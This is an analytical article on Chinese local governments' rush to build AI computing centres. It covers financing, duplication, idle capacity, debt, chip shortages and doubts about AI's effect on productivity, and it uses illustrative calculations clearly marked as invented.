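For years local governments funded much of their spending by selling land-use rights to property developers. The housing slump cut that income, and many localities now see AI infrastructure as the successor to property, according to the economist Sheng Songcheng and his colleagues Wang and Long in *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (2026). They list subsidies, special bonds and advances from local government financing vehicles as the sources of money. A special bond pays for a particular project, whose income is supposed to repay it. A financing vehicle is a company that borrows and invests on behalf of the local government that owns it.

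Central rules have made the borrowing easier. In December 2024 the State Council's general office allowed local governments to use special bonds as capital for computing projects, and raised the ceiling on such use from 25 to 30 per cent. Local governments can now borrow some of the capital, which is the part of a project's cost that a sponsor is meant to put up before borrowing the rest.

*Chine. Des centres de données vides* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that Chinese credit follows political priorities more than expected returns. Ferrario is a hostile critic of the system, but one of his examples comes from *Banyuetan*, a Xinhua magazine. Its reporters found three computing centres in one central province whose planned capacity was six times the demand planners expected there. Lenders have little reason to check demand forecasts if they trust a higher level of government to rescue the borrower.

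Subsidies draw companies into the same industries. *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a summary of Fang and colleagues' work by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that firms in favoured industries received 6 per cent more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to obtain long-term loans. New firms entered, but the measures that encouraged broad entry were associated with lower productivity. Cities that copied early adopters attracted smaller and less productive firms, with lower revenues and profits in the chosen industry. Fang and colleagues rightly call their findings descriptive, because the cities that copy may be weaker to begin with.

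Pan Helin blames the same tools, tax breaks and direct investment, for the overcapacity he fears. In remarks that Fu quotes, he says local governments use them to support new industries "blindly".

Debt does not always stop provinces from building AI projects. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) describes continuing data-centre construction in Guizhou, a poor and heavily indebted south-western province. Guizhou's cool air and renewable power make it much better suited to data centres than most places, but researchers think the centres bring limited economic benefit to residents.

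### Fear of missing out

Wang Yong of Peking University says that some local governments see developing traditional industries further as a sign of being outdated. Their attitude is understandable, because provincial leaders who build AI projects that disappoint will have failed alongside other provinces while following central policy, whereas leaders who decline to build will have failed alone if AI transforms the economy.

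At the 2025 Two Sessions, Tan Tieniu warned of localities that rush in together and scatter together, the same two phrases Xi later used in Ulanqab. In June 2026 Zhang Li, the head of a think tank under MIIT, made a similar complaint about "future industries", according to Trivium China's *MIIT think tank calls out herd behavior in future industries* (2026).

Wang's colleague Justin Yifu Lin said in an interview for China Daily's *Expert* (2024) that the use of new technology in traditional industries should count towards new quality productive forces. A province could then satisfy the central government by improving its existing factories, without building at the frontier. But improved factories impress visiting leaders less than a new AI park does, which may be why Lin's advice is hard to follow.

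Fu cites Guangxi, a region on the Vietnamese border, as an example of a local government joining in without good reason. Its Party secretary, Chen Gang, declared that it "cannot be absent" from AI, despite what Fu calls its limited relevance to the national industry. But Chen had a specific plan, in which companies would do their research in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, integrate products in Guangxi, and sell them in South-East Asia. Shi and Zou (2025), in *Guangxi to expand AI cooperation with ASEAN*, report his argument that Guangxi has abundant energy and lies between the rest of China and the nearly 700 million people of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

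This is close to the division of labour that critics of duplication want, and the central government supported it. On 29 August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" (Fortune, 2025). The NDRC also pledged more support for computing capacity at the time (Nurmamat, *China doubles down on AI*). Less than three weeks later, the NDRC co-hosted the meeting in Nanning, Guangxi's capital, that launched construction of an AI cooperation centre for China and ASEAN (Xinhua, *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched*, 2025). Guangxi is therefore a poor example of a region ignoring the central government.

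Guangxi is a better example of how visible results attract officials. It was promoting its plan in March 2025, during the rush that followed DeepSeek-R1. Work on a 19,000-square-metre exhibition centre began on 3 April, according to China Daily's *Exhibition Center of China-ASEAN AI center starts construction* (2025). By the end of August, local authorities had signed 51 domestic and 16 ASEAN projects and marked out a core zone of 7.78 square kilometres, according to China Daily's *China-ASEAN AI Center secures over 60 projects* (2025). Officials can count signed projects and floor space within months, but these don't prove that anyone in South-East Asia will buy the products. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu makes the general complaint that some localities chase investment totals and project numbers without linking their policies to actual benefits.

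Guangxi's case also shows a weakness in the official advice to suit projects to local conditions, because almost any province can find a special advantage in its climate, universities, power supply or borders. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) presents the 31 provincial-level regions as a layered system based on regional advantages. Some of these differences are real, but provinces can still give different reasons for building the same kind of data centre.

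### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how sensible local decisions can add up to a national loss. Suppose each of 31 provinces can build one intelligent computing centre (智算中心), a data centre with chips for training and running AI models, for 1 billion yuan. Customers will spend 12 billion yuan in total, however many centres there are, and the provinces that build share this revenue equally. Each of these provinces pays only 0.3 billion yuan of its centre's cost. Lenders or the central government cover the other 0.7 billion, through bad loans and subsidies.

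If all 31 provinces build, each earns 12 ÷ 31, or about 0.39 billion yuan, and still gains about 0.09 billion after paying its share of the cost. A province that stays out gets nothing, so it does better by building, regardless of what the others do. The country spends 31 billion yuan to earn 12 billion and loses 19 billion. The provinces together are 2.7 billion better off, while lenders and the central government are 21.7 billion worse off.

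The result depends mainly on how small a share of the cost each province bears. With *n* centres, building one is worthwhile for a province as long as 12 ÷ *n* is at least its share of the cost.

| Province's share of the cost (billion yuan) | Centres built | Gain per builder (billion yuan) | National result (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31 | about 0.09 | −19 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0 | −12 |
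| 1.0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

When provinces bear the full cost, only 12 centres can break even. A thirteenth would cut each builder's revenue to about 0.92 billion yuan, less than the cost of a centre. The country no longer loses money, but it still gains nothing, because each new centre takes customers from the existing ones and no province counts that as a cost. If one centre could serve everybody, the country would be 11 billion yuan better off with one than with twelve.

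Career incentives can bring the loss back even if each province pays the full 1 billion yuan for its centre. If a leader values the promotion prospects from a project as highly as 0.7 billion yuan of the province's money, the province will act as if the project cost it only 0.3 billion. All 31 provinces will then still build centres.

The other important assumption is that total revenue stays at 12 billion yuan. If it were 40 billion, 31 centres would earn about 1.29 billion each and the country would gain 9 billion. Much of the disagreement is about total revenue, because an official who expects demand for AI to soar can accept the example's reasoning and still want to build everywhere.

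### Robin Li and the duplicated models

Robin Li's November 2023 complaint about duplicated foundation models rests on similar reasoning about companies, which compete for a market that may need only a few suppliers and are each afraid of being left out. The case against duplication is arguably stronger for models than for computing centres, because a model needs to be trained only once and can then run wherever there are enough chips. But private firms risk mostly their investors' money and, unlike provinces, can go out of business.

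Later events have weakened Li's argument. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, both started in 2023, the year he made it. A rule that allowed only companies with an established foundation model to build them would probably have excluded both. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China at the frontier of the global model race and names Kimi K3 among the country's most striking recent releases.

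Some duplication in research is useful because nobody knows in advance which method will work. When several teams try different methods, the whole country can use the best result, especially if the developer publishes the model. Many of the other models no doubt wasted money, as Li predicted. But the success of Chinese models does little to justify thirty computing centres that rent out similar chips, because duplicating the centres doesn't test different methods.

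### The lesson of solar panels and electric vehicles

Critics and defenders of the AI rush both point to solar panels and electric vehicles. The Huanqiu commentary describes the early growth of both industries as wild, with money and talent pouring in without overall planning and localities duplicating low-grade projects. Supply exceeded demand, yet China emerged with some of the world's strongest solar, battery and car companies.

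Defenders conclude that the waste was worth it. They argue that with many local sponsors, no single official could kill a promising company by turning it down, and that the surviving firms had learned to cut costs in a fiercely competitive market. The NDRC has accepted part of this argument. In its annual report of March 2026, it promised to "allow appropriate surplus capacity" in emerging industries to encourage competition and innovation, according to Trivium China's *Beijing targets “appropriate surplus capacity” in emerging industries* (2026). For mature industries, the NDRC wants mergers, the closure of inefficient producers and, in the worst cases, limits on output. Officials must judge where appropriate surplus ends and disorderly competition begins, and a local leader with a project to defend will judge it leniently.

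The history only partly supports this defence, because central coordination also played a large part. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) credits the rise of electric vehicles and batteries to a long state research programme and two policies of 2010, a pilot scheme called "Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles" and subsidies for private buyers. These gave manufacturers early customers as well as money to build. A study excerpted in The East is Read's *When China's Industrial Policy Works* compares high-speed rail with the car industry and argues that success depends partly on whether the state can coordinate local governments, companies and ministries. Fang and colleagues' finding that follower cities did worse also suggests that many places paid but only a few benefited. The record supports having several strong competitors much better than it supports having a factory in every province.

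AI computing also differs from both industries in how quickly the equipment loses value. A surplus solar panel can be sold abroad at a low price and generate electricity for decades, but Sheng and colleagues put the working life of AI infrastructure at three to five years. They also note that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now releases a new generation every year. If chips worth 1 billion yuan lose their value evenly over four years, they lose 250 million yuan a year, whether or not anyone uses them. If customers arrive after two years, the chips have already lost half their value.

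Ferrario reports that data-centre operators expect to recover their investment in eight years on average, while customers usually sign one-year contracts. Buildings, cooling systems and power connections can last eight years, but the chips cannot, so an operator may have to replace them before recovering their cost. A province that overbuilds computing centres has perhaps three years for demand to catch up before the chips are outdated, which is less time than a province that overbuilt solar factories had.

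## Idle computing centres and scarce advanced chips

Analysts can measure the waste from duplicated computing centres better than most waste in the AI rush, because they can count empty racks and idle chips. In August 2026 Sheng Songcheng, who heads the research institute of the China Chief Economist Forum, and his colleagues argued that AI infrastructure showed signs of a "structural" surplus, meaning that China had too much inefficient computing and too little of the kind customers want.

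### Where the figures come from

Most of their figures come from other organisations, and some were old by August 2026. The newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reported on its website that nearly 150 intelligent computing centres were running in November 2024, with almost 400 more under construction or planned. By June 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency for data policy, counted more than 500 in use and nearly 400 still on the way, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a column on the business news site Huxiu. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of centre. If they do, the number in use more than tripled in nineteen months, and localities planned enough new projects to replace those that opened.

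Sheng and colleagues also write that governments and their financing vehicles account for about 35 per cent of investment. This is their weakest figure, because they give no source or date for it and do not say whether it counts money or projects. Guo Jin of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences instead divides the market by operator in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026). The three national telecom companies have 28 per cent, public cloud companies 25 per cent and specialised computing firms 22 per cent, which leaves about a quarter for platforms owned by local governments.

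The average utilisation figure of 30 per cent comes from a research institute belonging to Inspur, a large maker of AI servers. Sheng and colleagues give no date for it, while Guo dates it to 2025. Neither explains how the institute measured it. But Inspur probably did not exaggerate the problem, because it has little to gain from publicising idle servers.

A similar estimate, 36.8 per cent, has a clearer origin. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, calculated that China's intelligent computing facilities supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. A card is a circuit board carrying an AI chip, and a card-hour is one card available for one hour. Guo and *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in the official *Economic Daily*, both present this 2025 figure as the current rate. But capacity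 grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, so the rate may have changed considerably since 2025.

### Occupied racks and idle chips

The official figure, which measures rack occupancy, looks much better. At the end of June 2026, 71.4 per cent of racks in China's computing facilities held equipment, according to the MIIT data in Wang and Liu's *截至6月底我国智能算力规模同比增长177%* (2026). A rack counts as occupied once it holds a server, even if the server has no customers, so the figure does not measure utilisation, the share of available computing capacity that does useful work.

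The two figures also cover different facilities. MIIT's includes ordinary data centres, which store files and run websites, while Inspur's covers only intelligent computing centres. But both figures could be true of a single building. If 71.4 per cent of its racks held equipment, and that equipment did useful work 42 per cent of the time, utilisation would be 0.714 × 0.42, or about 30 per cent.

Sheng and colleagues cite an example from eastern China, taken from a survey by the financial news service Cailian Press. At a "thousand-card" centre, a common size for local projects, fewer than half of the racks held equipment, and customers used less than 40 per cent of the capacity of the installed servers. Less than 20 per cent of the centre's planned capacity was therefore in use.

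A western centre of the same size did worse. *Science and Technology Daily* reported occupancy below 50 per cent and use of the installed servers below 30 per cent, so less than 15 per cent of the planned capacity was in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run, or over 200,000 yuan for each card's worth of capacity in use, compared with about 30,000 yuan if all 1,000 cards had been busy.

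Utilisation itself has several meanings. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, lists five measures in use in the industry:

- whether racks contain equipment
- whether the equipment is running
- how heavily the chips are working
- how much of a training run is productive, after time lost to waiting and breakdowns
- whether the computing brings in orders and cash

Fang Lei, who chairs the computing company DataCanvas, says in *从一度电到“一度算力”* (2026), an interview with *China Securities Journal*, that most customers other than developers of foundation models struggle to use more than 20 per cent of the chips they rent. He compares them to people who hire a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. Fang has a commercial interest in this argument, because his company charges by the amount of computing consumed. But if he is roughly right, a fully rented centre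 can make money even with very low utilisation.

Guo's figures support this. Clusters of ten thousand cards or more generally have over 70 per cent of their racks occupied, partly because of long-term contracts, but use only 25 to 40 per cent of their servers' capacity. Most thousand-card centres that are state-owned or in the west use 25 to 45 per cent and lose money year after year. Because these ranges overlap, utilisation alone can't show which centres are failing. Contracts with paying customers are a more useful indicator, although Guo warns that even the large clusters risk heavy losses in their first two or three years.

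Some of the most alarming claims mix up these measures. A JPMorgan report cited an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle, but Guancha objects that this figure combines ordinary data centres, supercomputers and AI facilities. Guo contrasts China's 36.8 per cent with an expected vacancy rate of 1 per cent in North American data centres. That rate measures space without a tenant, so he should have compared it with Chinese occupancy. Huxiu's claim that more than half of the 500 centres are empty does not follow from low average utilisation.

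### From land to debt

On 25 November 2026 the Party newspaper *Study Times* published *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), whose title warns against a headlong rush to supply computing power. The article traces the centres without customers to the early boom, when many localities wanted an "entry ticket" (入场券) to the industry and secured land and resources before finding out what customers needed. Companies owned by local governments then bought low-end and mid-range chips "blindly". The chips could not keep up with the growing size of AI models, and adapting software to run on them was difficult and expensive.

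According to the *Economic Daily* commentary, many projects won approval without a clear idea of who would use them, and their owners found only after construction that local companies needed far less computing than planned. Sheng and colleagues add that some revenue forecasts were not backed by signed contracts.

The owner of an idle computing centre still has to pay for maintenance, electricity and interest while the chips lose value. The *Study Times* article warns that unrecovered costs will put long-term pressure on the cash flow and debts of local state firms and could even lead to financial risks.

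An example with invented numbers shows how the debt can grow. A local government financing vehicle borrows 100 million yuan at 4 per cent interest to equip a centre with chips that will last five years. The centre costs 10 million yuan a year to run and would earn 50 million a year if fully rented. Repaying the loan in five equal annual instalments takes about 22.5 million yuan a year on top of running costs, so the company must rent out about 65 per cent of the centre. If it rents out 20 per cent, its income covers only the running costs. It then has to borrow more to pay the interest, and after five years it owes about 122 million yuan.

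Some projects run out of money before they open. Nongshang Environment stopped all work at a computing centre in Guangzhou in early 2026, after its funding ran out and shareholders had failed to pay in their capital, according to Huxiu.

Early losses don't always mean a project has failed. Dawei Technology, a listed company, runs a data centre in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing. The company's revenue rose by 26 per cent to 259 million yuan in the first half of 2026, but it made a net loss of 70 million yuan. The main reason was that depreciation and interest costs rose while the new centre was still filling up. About 59 per cent of the first phase's racks held equipment. CFi's *大位科技AI算力需求爆发* (2026), an upbeat summary for investors, reports a signed contract for the second phase and provisional orders for the third. Dawei's lenders therefore have some evidence of future income.

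*以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026), an editorial by the business news group Yicai, responded to the *Study Times* article the next day. It argues that local state firms use the wrong kind of finance, borrowing as if computing centres were mature infrastructure that earned a steady rent, when the industry is young and many investments in it will fail. This is a good point, because a lender earns only the agreed interest if a centre succeeds but can lose the whole loan if it fails.

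The editorial argues less convincingly that private investors largely avoid the problem because they allow for obsolescence, for example by writing off equipment quickly. Guo reports heavy losses at traditional data-centre companies and small computing firms as well as at local state platforms. Sheng and colleagues find that some cloud companies spread the cost of AI chips over six years, although a chip stays competitive for only two or three, which understates the companies' losses in the early years.

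Borrowing for computing centres is a plausible risk to local finances, but its size is unknown because neither the editorial nor Sheng and colleagues estimate how much localities have borrowed. Sheng and colleagues want the government to issue a yellow warning when utilisation falls below 40 per cent and a red one below 30 per cent. Places under either warning would get no approvals for new centres and a smaller quota of special bonds the next year. With average utilisation near 30 per cent, a large part of the country might fall under a warning. Officials would first have to choose one definition of utilisation, because local governments would otherwise report whichever measure looked best.

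### Why advanced chips are scarce

Some local centres are looking for customers even though other providers have almost no spare computing power. Huxiu reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on an earnings call that almost no cards in the company's cloud servers were idle. According to the *Economic Daily* commentary, one leading model developer stopped taking new subscribers because it had almost reached the limit of its computing power.

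Chinese factories can't yet make enough advanced chips. Huxiu estimates that SMIC, the country's main contract chipmaker, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced line, while buyers want at least 4.2 million Chinese-made ones. Huawei takes about 43 per cent of the advanced capacity, and more than a dozen other firms compete for the rest. American export controls restrict imports, so some Chinese companies rent computing power abroad.

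Guo estimates the shortage of high-end computing at about 17 per cent, but the estimate is rough. He compares forecast demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second) with the 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity that China had at the end of June. Since the capacity figure includes low-end chips, the shortage of advanced ones in June was probably larger, although new capacity will have closed some of the gap since then.

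China can't end the shortage by pooling its idle chips, because large models need thousands of cards working on one task and constantly exchanging data. If the connections are slow, the cards spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Guancha claims that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 cards may achieve less than a well-tuned cluster of 200. For the same reason, ten small centres in different cities can't easily replace one large centre.

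Demand for a centre also depends on whose chips it uses. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips takes time and money. Guo finds that centres with Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend chips are generally full, while most of those with smaller brands stand idle. Some high-end cards have been so scarce that they were still valued at 70 per cent of their original price after five years of depreciation. The warning by Sheng and colleagues that AI hardware becomes almost worthless within a few years therefore fits unpopular chips much better than advanced ones. Localities that bought the unpopular chips earn little rent and can't sell the equipment to repay their loans.

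Better engineering can help some centres. The *Economic Daily* commentary describes an unnamed project whose staff did not know the chips' software well and whose utilisation stayed low for a long time. After the manufacturer sent engineers to tune the system, utilisation rose above 80 per cent. The case suggests that some idleness comes from poor operation rather than excess capacity, though a centre without customers would gain little from such help.

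### Why computing centres cannot replace property

Sheng and colleagues give four reasons why AI infrastructure won't replace property as a source of local growth, including its weaker effects on jobs and local trade. Property and its suppliers employed tens of millions of people, while a thousand-card centre needs only a few dozen staff. Home buyers also buy furniture, appliances and cars, and their neighbourhoods support shops, but a data centre brings none of this trade.

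The other two reasons are financial. Land sales and property taxes paid for further development, but computing centres earn too little to support a similar cycle, and some need subsidies every year to stay open. Buildings and land also kept their value long enough to serve as security for loans, whereas computing equipment becomes outdated too quickly.

Given the housing slump, this comparison slightly overstates the benefits of property, but it is still a good answer to officials who expect a computing centre to revive a local economy by itself. The case for building one has to depend on what its customers do with the computing, and if they are in another province, most of the benefit may go there.

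Beijing offers 100 million yuan in computing vouchers and construction subsidies, and Shenzhen offers 129 million. Sheng and colleagues think vouchers for shoppers might raise consumption far more. They don't test this, but they ask officials to compare the effects of both kinds of spending before deciding how to divide the money.

Some places have built a substantial computing industry. Ulanqab, the data-centre hub that Xi visited in October 2026, has attracted DeepSeek, ByteDance, Huawei, Alibaba and Apple, according to a Huxiu column. It reports an expansion from about 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5 gigawatts by June 2026, but the later figure includes centres that are only planned.

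### Can AI agents fill the empty centres?

Defenders of the building programme expect demand to catch up. Meng (2026), in *谋算力也应提效能*, a *People's Daily* commentary, compares computing to electricity, where China built ahead of demand for years and now has plenty of power for data centres. Meng argues that moderate spare capacity often leaves room for later growth, but also warns against rushing in headlong. However, most AI chips can't sit unused for decades and still be useful, as a power line can.

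The growth in demand is real and very fast. Experts in *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026), an *Economic Daily* discussion, say that China's models processed about 100 billion tokens (small pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. By July the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) was referring to hundreds of trillions. AI agents are one reason, because an agent may use a model many times to finish a single task. A report by Inspur and the market research firm IDC, covered in China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026), describes agents as multiplying token use. Inspur sells the servers that would meet this demand, but its institute also produced the 30 per cent utilisation estimate, so the company evidently sees no conflict between the two findings.

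Yin (2026) argues in *万亿智算产业建设，核心要回归供需匹配本质*, a commentary for *Securities Times*, that the AI computing industry has no general overcapacity. In Yin's view, supply from the main commercial operators is tight, and the idle capacity is mostly in small and medium-sized local projects that started in haste. Specialist firms have begun to take over running such centres, and some pilot projects now bring in more cash than they cost to operate.

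But rising demand does not fill all centres equally. Token use also grew enormously during 2025, yet CAICT estimates that customers left more than 60 per cent of the available card-hours unused that year. Tokens do not measure computing directly, since a small or efficient model needs much less computing for each one. Yang (2026), in *AI算力产业链业绩爆发*, reports that revenue at the chip designer Cambricon more than doubled in the first half of 2026, and that chip deliveries and electricity were becoming the main obstacles to new computing infrastructure. But hardware sales do not measure use either, because a chip counts as sold even if its buyer installs it in an empty centre.

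Speakers at an industry summit in Shanghai in November 2026 described both a shortage and a surplus of computing power. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business said that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). He also said that computing rental grew by 62 per cent in the year to the first quarter, while Meng's figures show that total intelligent computing capacity rose to two and a half times its earlier level over about the same period. Rental makes up only about 5 per cent of supply, so its slower growth doesn't disprove Xie's claim about total demand, but it is discouraging for local centres that depend on tenants.

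At the same event Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, divided the mismatch into three parts. Training needs large clusters, while inference (running a trained model) can use small groups of chips. Customers compete for capacity at busy hours and leave it idle at others, and operators don't charge less at quiet times to spread the load. Customers are also in places that lack power, not in the places where it is cheap.

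The regional figures show the last of these problems. An MIIT official gave the shares of capacity at a press conference, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The shares of demand are market estimates that Guo quotes without naming their source.

| Region | Share of intelligent computing capacity, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
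| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

Western China's share of computing capacity is about three times its share of demand. Distance makes the surplus hard to export, because the delay between some regions and Shanghai reaches 100 milliseconds, and Guo sets a limit of 5 milliseconds for the most urgent tasks, such as controlling a driverless car.

Agents may suit the idle centres better than earlier uses of AI did. They rely on inference, and CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) finds that small and medium-sized centres can handle inference, while training large foundation models requires clusters of ten thousand advanced cards. A delay of a tenth of a second would hardly matter when an agent spends an hour on a report, so the agent could run in western China, and at night. Centres with usable chips and competent operators therefore have a fair chance of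 finding customers. Centres with obscure chips and no software support have a much poorer chance, because customers can choose from a growing supply of newer equipment each year.

Localities and companies are contracting for new data centres before they know how much of the existing capacity agents will use. In the first seven months of 2026, the number and value of data-centre contracts worth at least 100 million yuan both rose by more than 18 per cent year on year, according to an incomplete count in TMTPost's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026). A computing centre usually takes two or three years to build, so many of these projects will need customers in 2028 or 2029.

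## Doubts about growth and returns on investment

Even a fully used computing centre adds little to the economy unless its customers do something valuable with the computing. Some Chinese scientists and officials doubt that customers can, because they think developers promise more than language models can deliver. Several economists accept that the technology works but doubt that it will raise national productivity soon. They could be right even if models improve enough to meet developers' promises.

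### Chinese scientists on the limits of language models

Three of the sceptics Fu quotes had different complaints. Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, said in December 2024 that people exaggerated isolated successes, generalised from them without regard to context, and promised too much. In April 2025 Sun Weimin of the CAC said that large models still had a long way to go before they could serve as tools of production. Zhu Songchun objected to the method itself, calling the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" and complaining that enthusiasm for large models had pushed basic research aside.

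Zhu makes the most detailed case. In a January 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas and colleagues write that he doubts larger models alone will produce general intelligence because he thinks nobody can interpret how they work, they may leak data, and they lack causal and mathematical reasoning. He wants a system that sets its own tasks and acts on built-in values. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end, so he has a professional stake in the argument.

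Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, added that the models use too much data and computing power, lose old abilities as they learn new ones, and can't detect their own errors or identify the causes. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the model developer Zhipu, was more moderate. He expected larger models to keep improving, but thought that human-level AI would also need experience of the physical world.

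Hannas and colleagues looked for the same doubts in research papers. Their searches found 78, mostly by Chinese authors. They rejected 15 as off topic and picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on the models' weaknesses. These papers show that Chinese researchers study the weaknesses, but not how many think the approach has failed. Some of the 24 are about adapting language models efficiently or teaching them specialist subjects, which suggests that the researchers planned to keep using them.

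The report itself supported the critics' view. It described language models as lacking a core "reasoning engine" and found no theoretical basis for hoping that reasoning would emerge from better next-word prediction.

Less than two years later, newer models had made much of this out of date. Zhou Li reviewed the latest Chinese models in a September 2026 essay for China's Chang'an Avenue Reading Club. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in an overall ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 from the American company Anthropic. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to the best closed models at solving software engineering problems. GLM-5.3, from Tang's company Zhipu, scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about security flaws in software, higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

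These comparisons measure Chinese models against American ones, and the Chinese models have nearly caught up. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", according to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026). In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) also rate China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but behind them in chips and cloud computing.

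The claim that language models can't reason is therefore out of date. To find an unfamiliar flaw in a program, a model has to work out what the code does over many steps. Sun's remark about production tools is also out of date, at least for programming. The complaint about computing is somewhat weaker too, because Kimi K3 activates only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time, or less than 4 per cent.

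Zhu's larger claim about general intelligence is harder to settle. Besides enlarging their models, developers have made other changes, such as training them to reason in steps, so he can still argue that size alone was not enough. But the results give little support for calling language models a dead end. Mei's complaint has held up best, because it also applies to test scores. A record score on a programming test is an isolated success, and it is weak evidence that a textile mill that buys the model will earn more.

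### Why better models may not raise productivity

Thousands of chief executives report that AI has had hardly any effect on productivity, according to *数千名企业CEO承认AI对就业和生产率的影响微乎其微* (Rogelberg, 2026), published by Fortune China. Rogelberg sees this as a repeat of what happened with computers. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow wrote that computers had changed everything except the productivity statistics. Productivity growth had averaged 2.9 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, then slowed to 1.1 per cent despite the spread of computers.

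Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, made the same comparison in July 2025. According to Fu's summary, Wu believed China's widespread investment in AI had not shown up in economy-wide productivity.

AI can still be useful despite the paradox. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) offered an explanation, which the Chinese journal *Comparative Studies* also published that year. Companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit from AI. These changes are slow, expensive and hard to measure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected AI investment to lower measured productivity at first and pay off later.

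Two Chinese economists, Cheng Wen and He Hanqi (2024), found support for this among high-technology firms. They used share prices to estimate the value of assets that official statistics miss, such as redesigned processes and staff skills, and concluded that these assets were large enough to cause the paradox. The method depends on investors pricing the firms correctly. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell by 43 per cent between late July and November 2026, and the companies' know-how surely did not shrink by that much in four months.

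Evidence from individual firms is more encouraging. *人工智能应用缓解新索洛悖论的机制研究*, a study by economists in Harbin and Tianjin, used data on listed Chinese companies from 2012 to 2023 and found that AI eased the new Solow paradox by improving the mix of staff and reducing organisational slack. But the data end in the year Chinese chatbots reached the public, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI. A firm can also do well by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to national output.

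A ShanghaiTech University policy note (2026) explains why economists disagree about longer-term growth. Some expect explosive growth once AI can improve itself. The American economist Charles Jones instead models production as a chain with "weak links", in which the tasks that AI can't speed up hold back the rest.

The same reasoning applies within a single company. Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026) reports that the United Nations' International Labour Organization found efficiency gains of 30 to 100 per cent in the core workflows of Chinese enterprises that had adopted AI. If these workflows take up a fifth of a firm's working hours and everything else stays the same, doubling their speed saves a tenth of all hours and raises output per hour by about 11 per cent. A 30 per cent gain raises it by about 5 per cent. Either would be a very good result, but much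 smaller than the gain in the workflows themselves.

In October, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarised an essay by the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao that combines several of these doubts and describes three paradoxes. The productivity paradox is that data-centre operators and software developers keep most of the gains while other industries stagnate. Polanyi's paradox is named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can put into words. Jiang argues that AI can edit documents and summarise meetings but can't master the unwritten knowledge that complex physical work requires. The innovation paradox is that a few rich companies steer research towards replacing and monitoring workers instead of making them more capable.

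Jiang's list of what AI can do understates the abilities of models that engineer software, though the argument about physical work is stronger. Jiang mainly criticises the United States and presents AI Plus as part of the remedy, along with open models, public computing infrastructure and tools designed around workers. The essay is therefore weak evidence that Chinese scholars doubt their own government's programme, although the first two paradoxes would apply in China too.

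### How investment counts as growth

The internet company Tencent's research institute argued in September 2025 that much of the GDP growth linked to AI came from investment rather than higher productivity. Investment raises GDP immediately. A new data centre counts as output in the year it is completed, whether or not anyone uses it later.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An economy produces 100 trillion yuan a year. Companies then spend 1 trillion yuan a year on data centres for two years, using domestic equipment and workers who would otherwise be unemployed. Nobody uses the finished centres, and the companies stop building in the third year.

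| Year | Data-centre spending (trillion yuan) | GDP (trillion yuan) | Hours worked (year 0 = 100) | Output per hour (year 0 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GDP grows by 1 per cent in the first year. The same spending in the second year adds nothing to growth, because only an increase in spending would. GDP falls when construction stops, and output per hour never changes.

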